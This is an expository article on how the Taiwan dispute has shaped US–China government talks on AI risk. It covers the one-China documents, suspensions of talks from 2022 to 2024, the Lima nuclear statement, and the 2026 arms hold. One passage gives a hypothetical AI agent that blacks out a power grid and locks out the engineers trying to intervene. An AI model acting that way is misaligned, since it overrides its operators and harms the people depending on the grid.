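# Taiwan as an obstacle to US–China dialogue on AI risk

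## The Taiwan dispute and the channels between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have held official talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. The two countries have the world's leading AI industries, and a serious AI accident or a weapon built with AI's help could harm both. They also disagree over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people that China claims as its territory and that the United States arms. Beijing has more than once cut off or refused talks on other subjects to protest US dealings with Taiwan, and it could do the same with talks on AI. Its broadest cutoff came after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022.

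### How Taiwan came to have its own government

The Qing Empire took Taiwan in 1683, made it a province in 1885 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. Revolutionaries then overthrew the Qing and in 1912 founded the Republic of China (ROC) on the mainland, which did not at first include Taiwan. In 1943 the US, British and Chinese leaders declared at Cairo that Japan must return Taiwan to the ROC, whose government took control there in October 1945. The Communists won the civil war that followed on the mainland and in 1949 established the People's Republic of China (PRC), which has never governed Taiwan. The defeated ROC government retreated to the island, and each side claimed to be the only lawful government of China.

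According to the US Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025), President Harry Truman indicated in January 1950 that the United States would not stand in the PRC's way if it tried to take Taiwan. He changed his mind because of the Korean War, and in June 1950 he ordered the US Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack on the island. In 1954 the United States signed a defence treaty with the ROC. It continued to recognise the government in Taipei as the government of all China until the end of 1978.

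### Beijing's principle and Washington's policy

Under Beijing's "one-China principle", there is one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the PRC government is its sole legal representative. The first chapter of *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), by China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, is titled "Taiwan Is Part of China - This Is an Indisputable Fact". Beijing prefers peaceful unification, but China Daily's *Highlights of white paper on national reunification* includes the line "we will not renounce the use of force". Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal affair, so it treats foreign arms sales to the island as interference in China.

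The US "one-China policy" sounds similar but concedes much less. Washington recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China. It *acknowledges*, without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and takes no position on who holds sovereignty over the island. Brookings' *A One-China Policy Primer* (2017) adds that the policy contains elements missing from Beijing's principle, including the US interest in a peaceful process. In *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations*, the China scholar Bonnie Glaser (2026) lists the statements that make up the policy: Washington opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, does not support Taiwan independence, and expects a peaceful settlement acceptable to the people of Taiwan. It takes no position on what that settlement should be, so either unification or independence would satisfy the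 policy if reached by consent.

The policy rests on several documents. Three are joint statements with Beijing, known as the Three Communiqués.

In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, issued at the end of President Richard Nixon's visit to China, the United States acknowledged "that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. Washington did "not challenge that position". The wording was clever because it described what other people believed, and in 1972 the governments in both Beijing and Taipei did believe it. The United States also reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement and said its ultimate objective was to withdraw its forces from Taiwan.

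The normalisation communiqué followed on 15 December 1978 and took effect on 1 January 1979, so writers date it to either year. The U.S. and Chinese governments' *Joint Communique* (1978) moved U.S. recognition from Taipei to Beijing and kept only "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with Taiwan. Washington announced at the same time that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan and withdraw its remaining troops.

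The negotiators had not settled US arms sales to Taiwan, and the Chinese side had warned that the issue would return. In the communiqué of 17 August 1982, the U.S. and Chinese governments (1982) recorded American statements that the United States did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading over a period of time to a final resolution". They set no date. These statements follow a paragraph in which the United States welcomes China's policy of striving for a peaceful resolution, and they open with the words "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". The text does not explicitly make the reductions conditional on peace, but American officials have read them that way from the start, so each government can cite the same text to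 accuse the other of bad faith.

### The Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances

The loss of the defence treaty alarmed many in Congress, and members added security provisions to President Jimmy Carter's bill for unofficial relations with Taiwan. The *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) became law on 10 April. Under the Act, the United States "will make available to Taiwan" the arms it needs for sufficient self-defence. US policy is to treat any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace in the Western Pacific, and to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation, does most of what an embassy would do.

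Congress did not promise that the United States would defend Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) traces "strategic ambiguity" to this omission. Under this practice, Washington does not specify whether it would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) notes that observers have still taken US policy to imply some commitment to intervene, at least if Washington judges that Beijing, not Taipei, is at fault.

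The Six Assurances date from the summer of 1982, when Taiwan's leaders feared what Washington might be conceding in the third communiqué. On 14 July James Lilley, director of the American Institute in Taiwan, acting on President Ronald Reagan's authority, told President Chiang Ching-kuo what the United States had not agreed to. A month later Secretary of State George Shultz sent a reworded version that Taipei could make public. The institute has posted the cables in full, and they differ in important ways.

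| Subject | July cable, for Taiwan's president | August cable, for publication |
|---|---|---|
| End date for arms sales | "have not agreed to set a date certain" | "Has not agreed to set a date" |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | "have not agreed to prior consultation" | "Has not agreed to consult with the PRC" |
| Mediation between Taipei and Beijing | has not agreed to any such role | will not play such a role |
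| Taiwan Relations Act | has not agreed to revise it | has not agreed to revise it |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | has not agreed to take any position | has not altered its position |
| Pressing Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing | "we will never do so" | will not exert pressure |

Most of these assurances are worded in the past tense, as reports on a negotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) counts one forward-looking assurance in the July text and two in the August text, and finds that the varying tenses leave it unclear how far the assurances guide future policy. Later writers tend to word them more strongly. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) says the United States promised that it "will not consult" China on arms transfers, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*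 says it agreed "not to consult". Neither cable contains such a promise. A president who discusses an arms sale with Beijing would therefore breach the assurances as popularly read, but not as literally worded. This difference has mattered in practice since January 2026, as the White House has delayed formally notifying Congress of a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan.

Lilley was also instructed to tell Chiang that any significant Chinese move towards a more hostile stance "will invalidate any understanding we may reach with Beijing" on arms.

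### "Does not support" and "opposes"

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, traces the phrase "does not support Taiwan independence" to the 1982 communiqué, in which Washington said it did not intend to work towards either "two Chinas" or a separate China and Taiwan. With this phrase, the United States promises only that it will not help Taiwan become formally independent.

Beijing would like Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence. The United States already opposes unilateral changes by either side, including a sudden declaration of independence by Taipei. That objection is to how a change is made, and it applies to Beijing as much as Taipei. Opposing independence would go further, because Washington would be objecting to a particular outcome even if both sides of the strait freely accepted it. Glaser warns that this would lead allies to think Washington was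 giving up its neutrality on Taiwan's final status.

Opposing independence would also call for action. Jennifer Welch, a former director for China and Taiwan at the US National Security Council, told Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, that it "implies an active effort to contain what Beijing sees as pro-independence forces". This is difficult largely because Beijing applies the label "pro-independence" to much that falls short of a declaration of independence. The Heritage Foundation's *Opposing Taiwan Independence Would Increase Risks of War* calls the move that Washington would be opposing "fictional". If the United States adopted the stronger verb, Beijing could more easily present Taipei as the party at fault in a crisis, and the implied American commitment depends on who is at fault.

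### The AI dangers and the places to discuss them

American and Chinese officials have discussed three broad kinds of AI danger. The first is accidents and loss of control, where a system does harm that nobody intended or that its operators cannot stop. For example, an AI agent managing a power grid might misread a fault, black out a region and lock out the engineers trying to intervene. The second is misuse by non-state groups. A terrorist cell could use a model made in either country to work out how to produce and spread a pathogen, which could then reach both countries. The third is military and nuclear use. Software that sorts early-warning data could mistake a sensor error for a missile launch and leave a president minutes to decide whether to fire back. That danger lies behind the Lima statement of November 2024, in which the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision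 to use nuclear weapons. This third kind of danger is tied to the Taiwan dispute because the Taiwan Strait is the most likely place for the two armed forces to meet in a crisis with such software running.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials meet private experts, usually without committing their governments to anything. Track 2 is limited to private experts, such as scholars and company researchers, though governments may authorise the meetings and read the results. Only Track 1 can produce a government commitment. It is also the easiest to use for protest, because a government can show displeasure by withdrawing its own officials.

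Track 1 runs through several channels. The two leaders meet, telephone and exchange letters. The State Department and China's foreign ministry handle general diplomacy, and the defence ministries and military commanders discuss how to avoid clashes at sea and in the air. Economic and trade officials deal with tariffs, investment and export controls. AI does not fit neatly into any one of these channels. A discussion of nuclear command belongs with the military, but one about criminals misusing commercial models could take place in almost any of them. The choice of channel therefore helps determine which disputes could disrupt the AI talks.

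### Linkage and insulation

A government uses linkage when it makes progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Washington practised it over Taiwan, though people now associate it with Beijing. In *1982 Reagan Memo DECLASSIFIED*, President Reagan (1982) made any reduction in arms sales to Taiwan depend on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and called this linkage "a permanent imperative of U.S. foreign policy".

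Insulation, the opposite practice, means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on others. Negotiators came close to this in 1978, when they set arms sales aside and established diplomatic relations anyway. But by October 1981 ministers were discussing arms sales again, because both governments recognised that the issue "would seriously hamper" relations if they left it alone.

Linking Taiwan to wider relations does not always stop talks. Beijing suspended talks over Taiwan in later disputes, but in 1971 it gave the island as the reason to hold them. *Nixon's China's Visit and "Sino-U.S. Joint Communiqué*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces a message that Beijing sent to Washington in April of that year. In it the Chinese government insisted that relations could not be fundamentally restored until US forces left Taiwan. It said only high-level talks could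 resolve this, and offered to receive an American envoy or Nixon himself. Nixon went to Beijing ten months later, while US forces were still on the island.

Observers disagree about whether Washington and Beijing can sustain official talks on AI risk while the Taiwan dispute remains unresolved. Beijing holds that Taiwan comes first and that American conduct towards the island sets the limits of cooperation on everything else. Other observers think US limits on selling China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing power matter more, and would hold back serious talks even if the strait were quiet. Others believe the two governments can keep AI talks separate from the dispute, because each needs protection from the other's accidents whatever it thinks about Taiwan. Some in Taipei fear that Washington may make concessions on Taiwan for the sake of the talks, such as delaying weapons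 or changing a verb in a presidential statement.

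## What happened to the talks from 2022 to 2024

### Pelosi's visit and the eight countermeasures

Nancy Pelosi flew into Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. No American politician of her rank had visited in 25 years. On 4 August the Chinese military began exercises in six zones just off Taiwan's coasts, and Chinese officials told state media that missiles had flown over the island, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). On 5 August Beijing turned to its dealings with the United States and cancelled three sets of military talks:

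- the Theater Commanders Talk, between the senior officers who run each side's forces in the region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular policy meeting of the two defence ministries
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents.

China also suspended cooperation on the repatriation of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

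AI was not on the 2022 list because no official AI channel existed yet. American and Chinese officials first met formally on the subject in May 2024. The 2022 measures are therefore evidence of how Beijing treats channels that resemble AI risk talks, such as those on military accidents and shared global dangers.

Beijing did not cancel trade talks or contacts between the two presidents, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali, Indonesia, that November. The two defence ministers met in Cambodia the following week. But the three sets of talks that Beijing had cancelled did not resume for 15 months. The Pentagon reporter Noah Robertson (2024) writes in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that Chinese forces grew more aggressive towards American ones in the region during that time. The two militaries were therefore not meeting to discuss accidents while accidents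 were becoming more likely.

### The balloon

The next rupture, which was unrelated to Taiwan, began in late January 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. On 3 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. China's defence minister then refused a call from his US counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The affair derailed the progress the presidents had made in Bali, according to Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*.

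Senior diplomacy recovered fairly quickly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dated the renewed effort to May 2023 in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), and Blinken visited Beijing in June. This time Washington had called off the most important meeting, so calling off meetings is not unique to Beijing or to disputes over Taiwan.

The military talks did not recover when the other talks did, and by then Beijing had more than one reason for refusing them. General Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023, was under US sanctions over purchases of Russian arms, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it turned down a meeting with Austin that June. Robertson reports that a senior US defence official later listed Pelosi's visit, the balloon and sanctions as the reasons Beijing had given over the years for not talking. Pelosi's visit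 clearly closed the military channels in August 2022, but it is much harder to say that Taiwan alone kept them closed until November 2023.

### Woodside

Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to resume high-level military communication and all three sets of talks that Beijing had cancelled. End and Kemp (2023) reported that Biden called the return of the military hotline "critically important". Counternarcotics cooperation also resumed, with a new working group.

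At their 2023 meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) refers only to "government talks on AI", with no mention of risk or safety. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that the two sides had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

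American officials had hoped to bar AI from the systems that command nuclear weapons, but the summit produced no formal discussions on that. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* described the failure as unsurprising, since the two countries seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI of any kind.

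Xi told Biden that Taiwan remained the most important and most sensitive issue between them. He asked Washington to honour its commitment not to support Taiwan independence, "stop arming Taiwan", and support China's peaceful reunification. He said reunification was "unstoppable". US officials told Bloomberg News that Xi also denied reports that China was preparing a mass invasion (*Biden and Xi strike deals on military communications, fentanyl, AI*, 2023).

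Biden repeated that the United States did not support Taiwan independence, as he had in Bali, but conceded neither of the other requests. Three months before the summit, his administration had told Congress that it would offer Taiwan $80 million under a military financing programme normally reserved for sovereign states, the first such offer to the island. A month after the summit, it announced a $300 million package of military electronics. Both figures come from Liang (2024), *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. Beijing reopened the military channels without any visible American concession on arms.

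Some channels reopened slowly. In late August 2024, more than nine months after the presidents had agreed that theatre commanders would talk by telephone, Sullivan was still describing a plan for such a call as "a very positive outcome" of his visit to Beijing. Pelosi's visit closed that channel for about two years, counting until the commanders could actually speak.

### Geneva

Beijing went ahead with the AI talks despite having several occasions to call them off over Taiwan. In January 2024 Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, as president. In February Washington approved another $75 million of military electronics for the island. In April Biden signed a law that set aside $2 billion in military financing for it, Liang reports. The AI meeting took place about three weeks later.

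The first US–China meeting on AI took place behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between delegations from several agencies on each side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the meeting covered AI risk and safety and followed from the Biden–Xi summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two governments issued separate summaries the next day. Watson described the discussions as "candid and constructive", while Beijing said officials had exchanged views "in-depth, professionally, and constructively". Each side also criticized the other. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to US "restrictions and pressure" on the technology.

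Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese summary, judged that the meeting produced very limited consensus and no agreement. Sullivan later conceded that it had produced no significant results, though he thought it mattered that the two sides had met at all and had identified areas of risk for further work.

A month later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the US side, told a Council on Foreign Relations conference that at the Geneva talks China had not accepted the American position that autonomous systems should have no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he still wanted the talks to continue, "to have a channel open, if and when that becomes useful and needed".

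Lai took office on 20 May, six days after the Geneva meeting. On 23 and 24 May the Chinese military held large drills around Taiwan, which it described as punishment for separatist acts. Because the Geneva meeting came before these events, it is not evidence that Beijing was willing to hold AI talks during a Taiwan crisis. Officials may have wanted to finish the meeting before the crisis began.

On 31 May, Austin and China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, met for the first time, in Singapore. Beijing had directed its anger over the inauguration at Taipei and kept its channels to Washington open. Still, analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned on 21 May that it was "impossible to fully compartmentalise dialogue" on AI from overall relations.

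### The arms control talks

Beijing next suspended talks on nuclear arms control, a subject close to AI risk. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before the Woodside summit, for their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. The Americans wanted to avert an unconstrained arms race. The Chinese side stressed that dialogue had to rest on "mutual respect", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*.

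There was no second round. On 17 July 2024, a reporter from the state-run China News Service asked China's foreign ministry about American complaints that China had been declining to hold one. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere for continuing the arms control consultations", and that China had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round. "The responsibility fully lies with the US," he said. Lin did not rule out more talks, but he said the United States would first have to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange". The full exchange is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024).

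Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesperson, called the decision "unfortunate" the same day. He said China had chosen "to follow Russia's lead" in holding that arms control could not proceed while it had other disputes with the United States (*Department Press Briefing*, 2024). He added that this approach "undermines strategic stability" and that Washington would keep strengthening its partners' defences against Chinese threats.

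Lin did not name a particular sale. Washington had announced the two most recent ones in June. The first, on June 5, was $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters. The second, on June 18, was $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

Arms sales to Taiwan may not fully explain the suspension. The American complaints came before Beijing publicly gave arms sales as the reason, so Beijing had apparently been avoiding a second round for some time. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, had said in June that China was reluctant to hold any discussion implying limits on the rapid growth of its nuclear arsenal. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), Gregory Kulacki, who follows East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, also suspected other motives, pointing to the rest of Lin's answer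 and the disappointing results of earlier official and private talks. If these doubts are right, the arms sales gave Beijing a respectable reason to suspend talks that it did not much want.

Beijing did not extend the suspension to other subjects. Six weeks later Sullivan spent three days in Beijing and reported 14 hours of meetings, in which the two sides discussed "another round of AI safety and risk talks". He also saw General Zhang Youxia, the vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, the first such meeting for a US official in eight years. So that summer, while the same arms sales were in dispute, Beijing refused to discuss nuclear arms control but was willing to plan more talks on AI. Planning talks committed Beijing to little, however, and the second AI round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

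### The Lima statement

Autumn 2024 was a bad time for a joint statement on anything military. On 14 October the Chinese military staged another large drill around Taiwan. Late that month Washington approved about $2 billion in arms sales to the island. The package included up to $828 million in radars and up to $1.16 billion in air defence systems, with advanced surface-to-air missiles that the United States had not sold Taiwan before. Beijing promised "resolute countermeasures", CNN (2024) reported.

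Yet on 16 November, about three weeks after the sale, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a common text, and each government published its own account: the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The accounts differ by a single verb on nuclear weapons and by more on other AI issues.

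| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the leaders "affirmed" | The same words, but the presidents "stressed" this need |
| AI risk and safety | They agreed on a need to "address the risks of AI systems", make AI safer and cooperate more internationally | They affirmed the need to "enhance international cooperation"; no mention of risk or safety |
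| Benefits of AI | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good for all" |
| Other military AI | Both stressed developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |

As at Woodside, Beijing's published version of the AI discussion was less about danger than Washington's.

The nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). China had not accepted the idea at Woodside or in Geneva. Sullivan writes that China hesitated because its officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would have visibly separated China's position from Russia's. He does not mention Taiwan as an obstacle. His account comes from one side, and he has reason to be proud of the result, but he was close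 to the negotiation and had no obvious motive to leave Taiwan out.

Why Beijing changed its mind is unknown. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had moved, since it had declined to join a similar commitment in Seoul that autumn. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," but did not explain what had changed (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, interprets his briefing as a sign that the two governments had been talking in much more depth than outsiders had guessed.

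Xi accepted the statement on nuclear weapons without softening his position on Taiwan. At the same meeting he named four "red lines" for China, with the Taiwan question first, and asked Washington to oppose Taiwan independence "unequivocally". He also listed AI among the global challenges on which the two countries needed to cooperate. He did not make his acceptance of the nuclear statement conditional on US concessions over Taiwan.

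The statement commits the two governments to very little. It is not a treaty and has no means of verification, and neither readout defines "human control". It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still sort the warning data and recommend a response as long as a person gives the order. A president with a few minutes to judge a false alarm would still count as being in control. The statement does not cover conventional weapons, including any that the two sides might use around Taiwan.

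The statement also required no change in US policy, since the United States had already adopted the same rule. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and described the statement as a basic principle to build on. Asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, then president-elect, would carry it out, he said, "No, obviously not." According to a news report carried by ThePrint, it was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

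### The refusal in Vientiane

Within days of the Lima meeting, Dong declined Austin's request to meet in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, where both were attending a gathering of Asian defence ministers. It was the first time in a year that Beijing had paused high-level military talks.

China cited Taiwan as its reason for declining the meeting. Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesperson, said that the United States could not undermine China's core interests there and still deal with the Chinese military "as if nothing is wrong", according to CGTN's *U.S. responsible for failure of the China-U.S. defense ministers' meeting* (2024). The US defence official who spoke to Robertson doubted that this explanation was sincere. Austin called the refusal unfortunate but told reporters, "I don't think that it has any sort of implications for the future," according to Reuters' *Chinese defense minister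 declines meeting with Pentagon chief* (2024).

Xi had just met Biden despite the arms sale over which Dong refused to meet Austin. A plausible reason is that Beijing had more to lose by cancelling the summit, which would have deprived Xi of his last meeting with Biden and unsettled relations just before a new president took office. Dong's post is largely ceremonial, and American officials admit that meetings with him accomplish little. Refusing to meet in Vientiane let Beijing protest publicly, through the ministry most obviously concerned with arms sales, while losing almost nothing.

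### The episodes compared

| Date | What set it off | Channel affected | How long it stayed shut | What reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taipei | Three sets of military talks; cooperation in five other areas | 15 months for the military talks, longer in practice for theatre commanders | Woodside summit |
| February 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | Blinken's trip to Beijing; a call between defence ministers | About four months for Blinken's trip | Renewed diplomacy from May 2023 |
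| May 2024 | Lai's inauguration, after the Geneva AI talks | None with Washington; drills around Taiwan | – | – |
| July 2024 | Arms sales, by Beijing's account | Nuclear arms control talks | Still shut at the end of 2024 | – |
| October–November 2024 | Arms sales of about $2 billion | One meeting of defence ministers | No further meeting before Biden left office | – |

The size of an arms sale is a poor predictor of Beijing's reaction. After $660 million in sales in June 2024, Beijing announced that it was holding off arms control talks indefinitely. The October sales were three times as large, but Beijing refused only one meeting and agreed to the Lima statement. Its broadest suspension of talks followed a visit rather than an arms sale.

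The kind of channel seems to affect whether Beijing closes it over Taiwan. After 2022, every US channel that Beijing closed over Taiwan concerned weapons or the armed forces. Diplomats and White House staff ran the AI talks in Geneva, and Beijing did not close them. This staffing may have protected the talks, but one meeting and plans for another are a very small sample. The Taiwan dispute, the dispute over chips, or the American election calendar could explain why the second round did not take place.

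Beijing also faced no provocation on the scale of Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan once the AI talks had begun. Pelosi's successor as speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei, and no later speaker made the trip in this period. By the end of 2024, Beijing had kept the AI talks going through US arms sales to Taiwan and a Taiwanese presidential inauguration, but it had not yet had to choose between continuing the talks and protesting as it had over Pelosi's visit.

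## What happened to the talks in 2025 and 2026

### Busan and the December arms sale

The AI talks did not resume during Donald Trump's first year back in office. American and Chinese officials held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. For much of 2025 the two governments were fighting a trade war over tariffs, rare earth metals and chips.

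Trump and Xi Jinping paused their trade fight in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, but their deal did not restart the AI talks. China promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, effectively lift its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The two sides also agreed to a one-year truce on tariffs, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

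About seven weeks later, the Trump administration announced roughly $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest package Washington had ever offered the island and more than five times the size of the October 2024 sale. The announcement "triggered an angry reaction from China", according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Beijing imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten executives on 26 December, and its military held live-fire drills around Taiwan on 29 and 30 December.

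Beijing does not appear to have suspended any talks with Washington over the sale. Trade negotiations continued, and Trump visited Beijing five months later. There were no AI talks to suspend, and Beijing had already put off the nuclear arms control talks in July 2024.

Some well-connected Chinese experts called for more contact on AI soon after the sale. At the Davos forum in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, proposed reviving the official talks, according to aisafetychina. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Neither spoke for the government, but both would probably have kept quiet if Beijing had decided to withhold AI talks as punishment for the sale.

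### The arms hold

In January 2026 Congress informally cleared another arms package for Taiwan, worth roughly $14 billion. The White House must formally notify Congress before a sale of that size can go ahead, and by early November it had not done so, according to the German Marshall Fund. The package includes air defence missiles and surface-to-air missile systems. It would overtake the December sale as the largest ever, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews.com.

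The administration says American forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. The shortage may be real, but it does not fully explain the delay. Congress had cleared the package weeks before the United States and Israel began the war in late February. Notifying Congress would not by itself take missiles out of American stocks, because Taiwan would still have to sign contracts and wait for delivery.

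Trump has suggested another reason for the delay. In a television interview at the time of his May visit to Beijing, he said that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip". According to the German Marshall Fund, he also said he had discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail" and described the package as held "in abeyance". Both explanations may be true, since a president who was short of missiles could also use the delay as leverage.

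Earlier administrations also delayed arms for Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund counts three previous disruptions since 2005, the longest from 2011 to 2015, and says they often happened because American officials worried about losing Beijing's cooperation. Trump has been unusually open about treating the weapons as something to bargain with.

By August, American hawks were pressing Trump to approve the arms package for Taiwan before Xi's planned autumn visit to Washington. Observers warned in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) that Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the package to increase pressure on Beijing.

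### The Beijing summit

Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead from 13 to 15 May 2026 despite several disputes unrelated to Taiwan. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists US sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces, and on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

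China's foreign ministry announced after the summit that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested before the summit that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", aisafetychina reports. The talks could therefore cover safety more broadly than Bessent described.

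Xi also warned Trump about Taiwan, calling it the most important issue between the two countries and saying that mishandling it would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to *Arms, chips and communiqués*. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* notes that an official American summary of the summit's results did not mention Taiwan. Trump told an interviewer that month, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent." This came close to the language Beijing wants, though it was an offhand remark and his officials insisted that policy had not changed.

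There is no public sign that Xi made the AI dialogue conditional on anything Trump did about Taiwan. But the warning applied to the whole relationship, including the new dialogue. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, saw only uncertain promise in the newly announced channels.

Bessent said the AI talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks, days before Xi arrived in the United States. Neither government explained the delay.

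### The threat to cancel Xi's visit

Trump had announced that he would host Xi at the White House on 24 September. On 12 September the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that China had told the United States it would cancel the summit if Washington approved any new arms for Taiwan first. The report, carried by The Straits Times, cited several unnamed people familiar with relations between the two countries. One of them said Beijing was being cooperative and was "not hindering dialogue" with Washington.

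Beijing had protested more cautiously over the October 2024 sale, when it refused a meeting between defence ministers but kept Xi's meeting with Joe Biden. By September 2026 it was willing to risk the presidents' meeting. It had good reason to expect this to work, because Trump badly wanted diplomatic successes before the congressional elections in November, according to The Straits Times, and he had already called the weapons a negotiating chip.

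The White House did not approve the package before the visit. On 9 September the Heritage Foundation (2026) had described it as still stuck in a White House review and predicted that China would seek further delay. Trump never tested the threat, so we cannot know whether Xi would have stayed at home. The threat may not have been why Trump held back, since he had already been holding the package for eight months.

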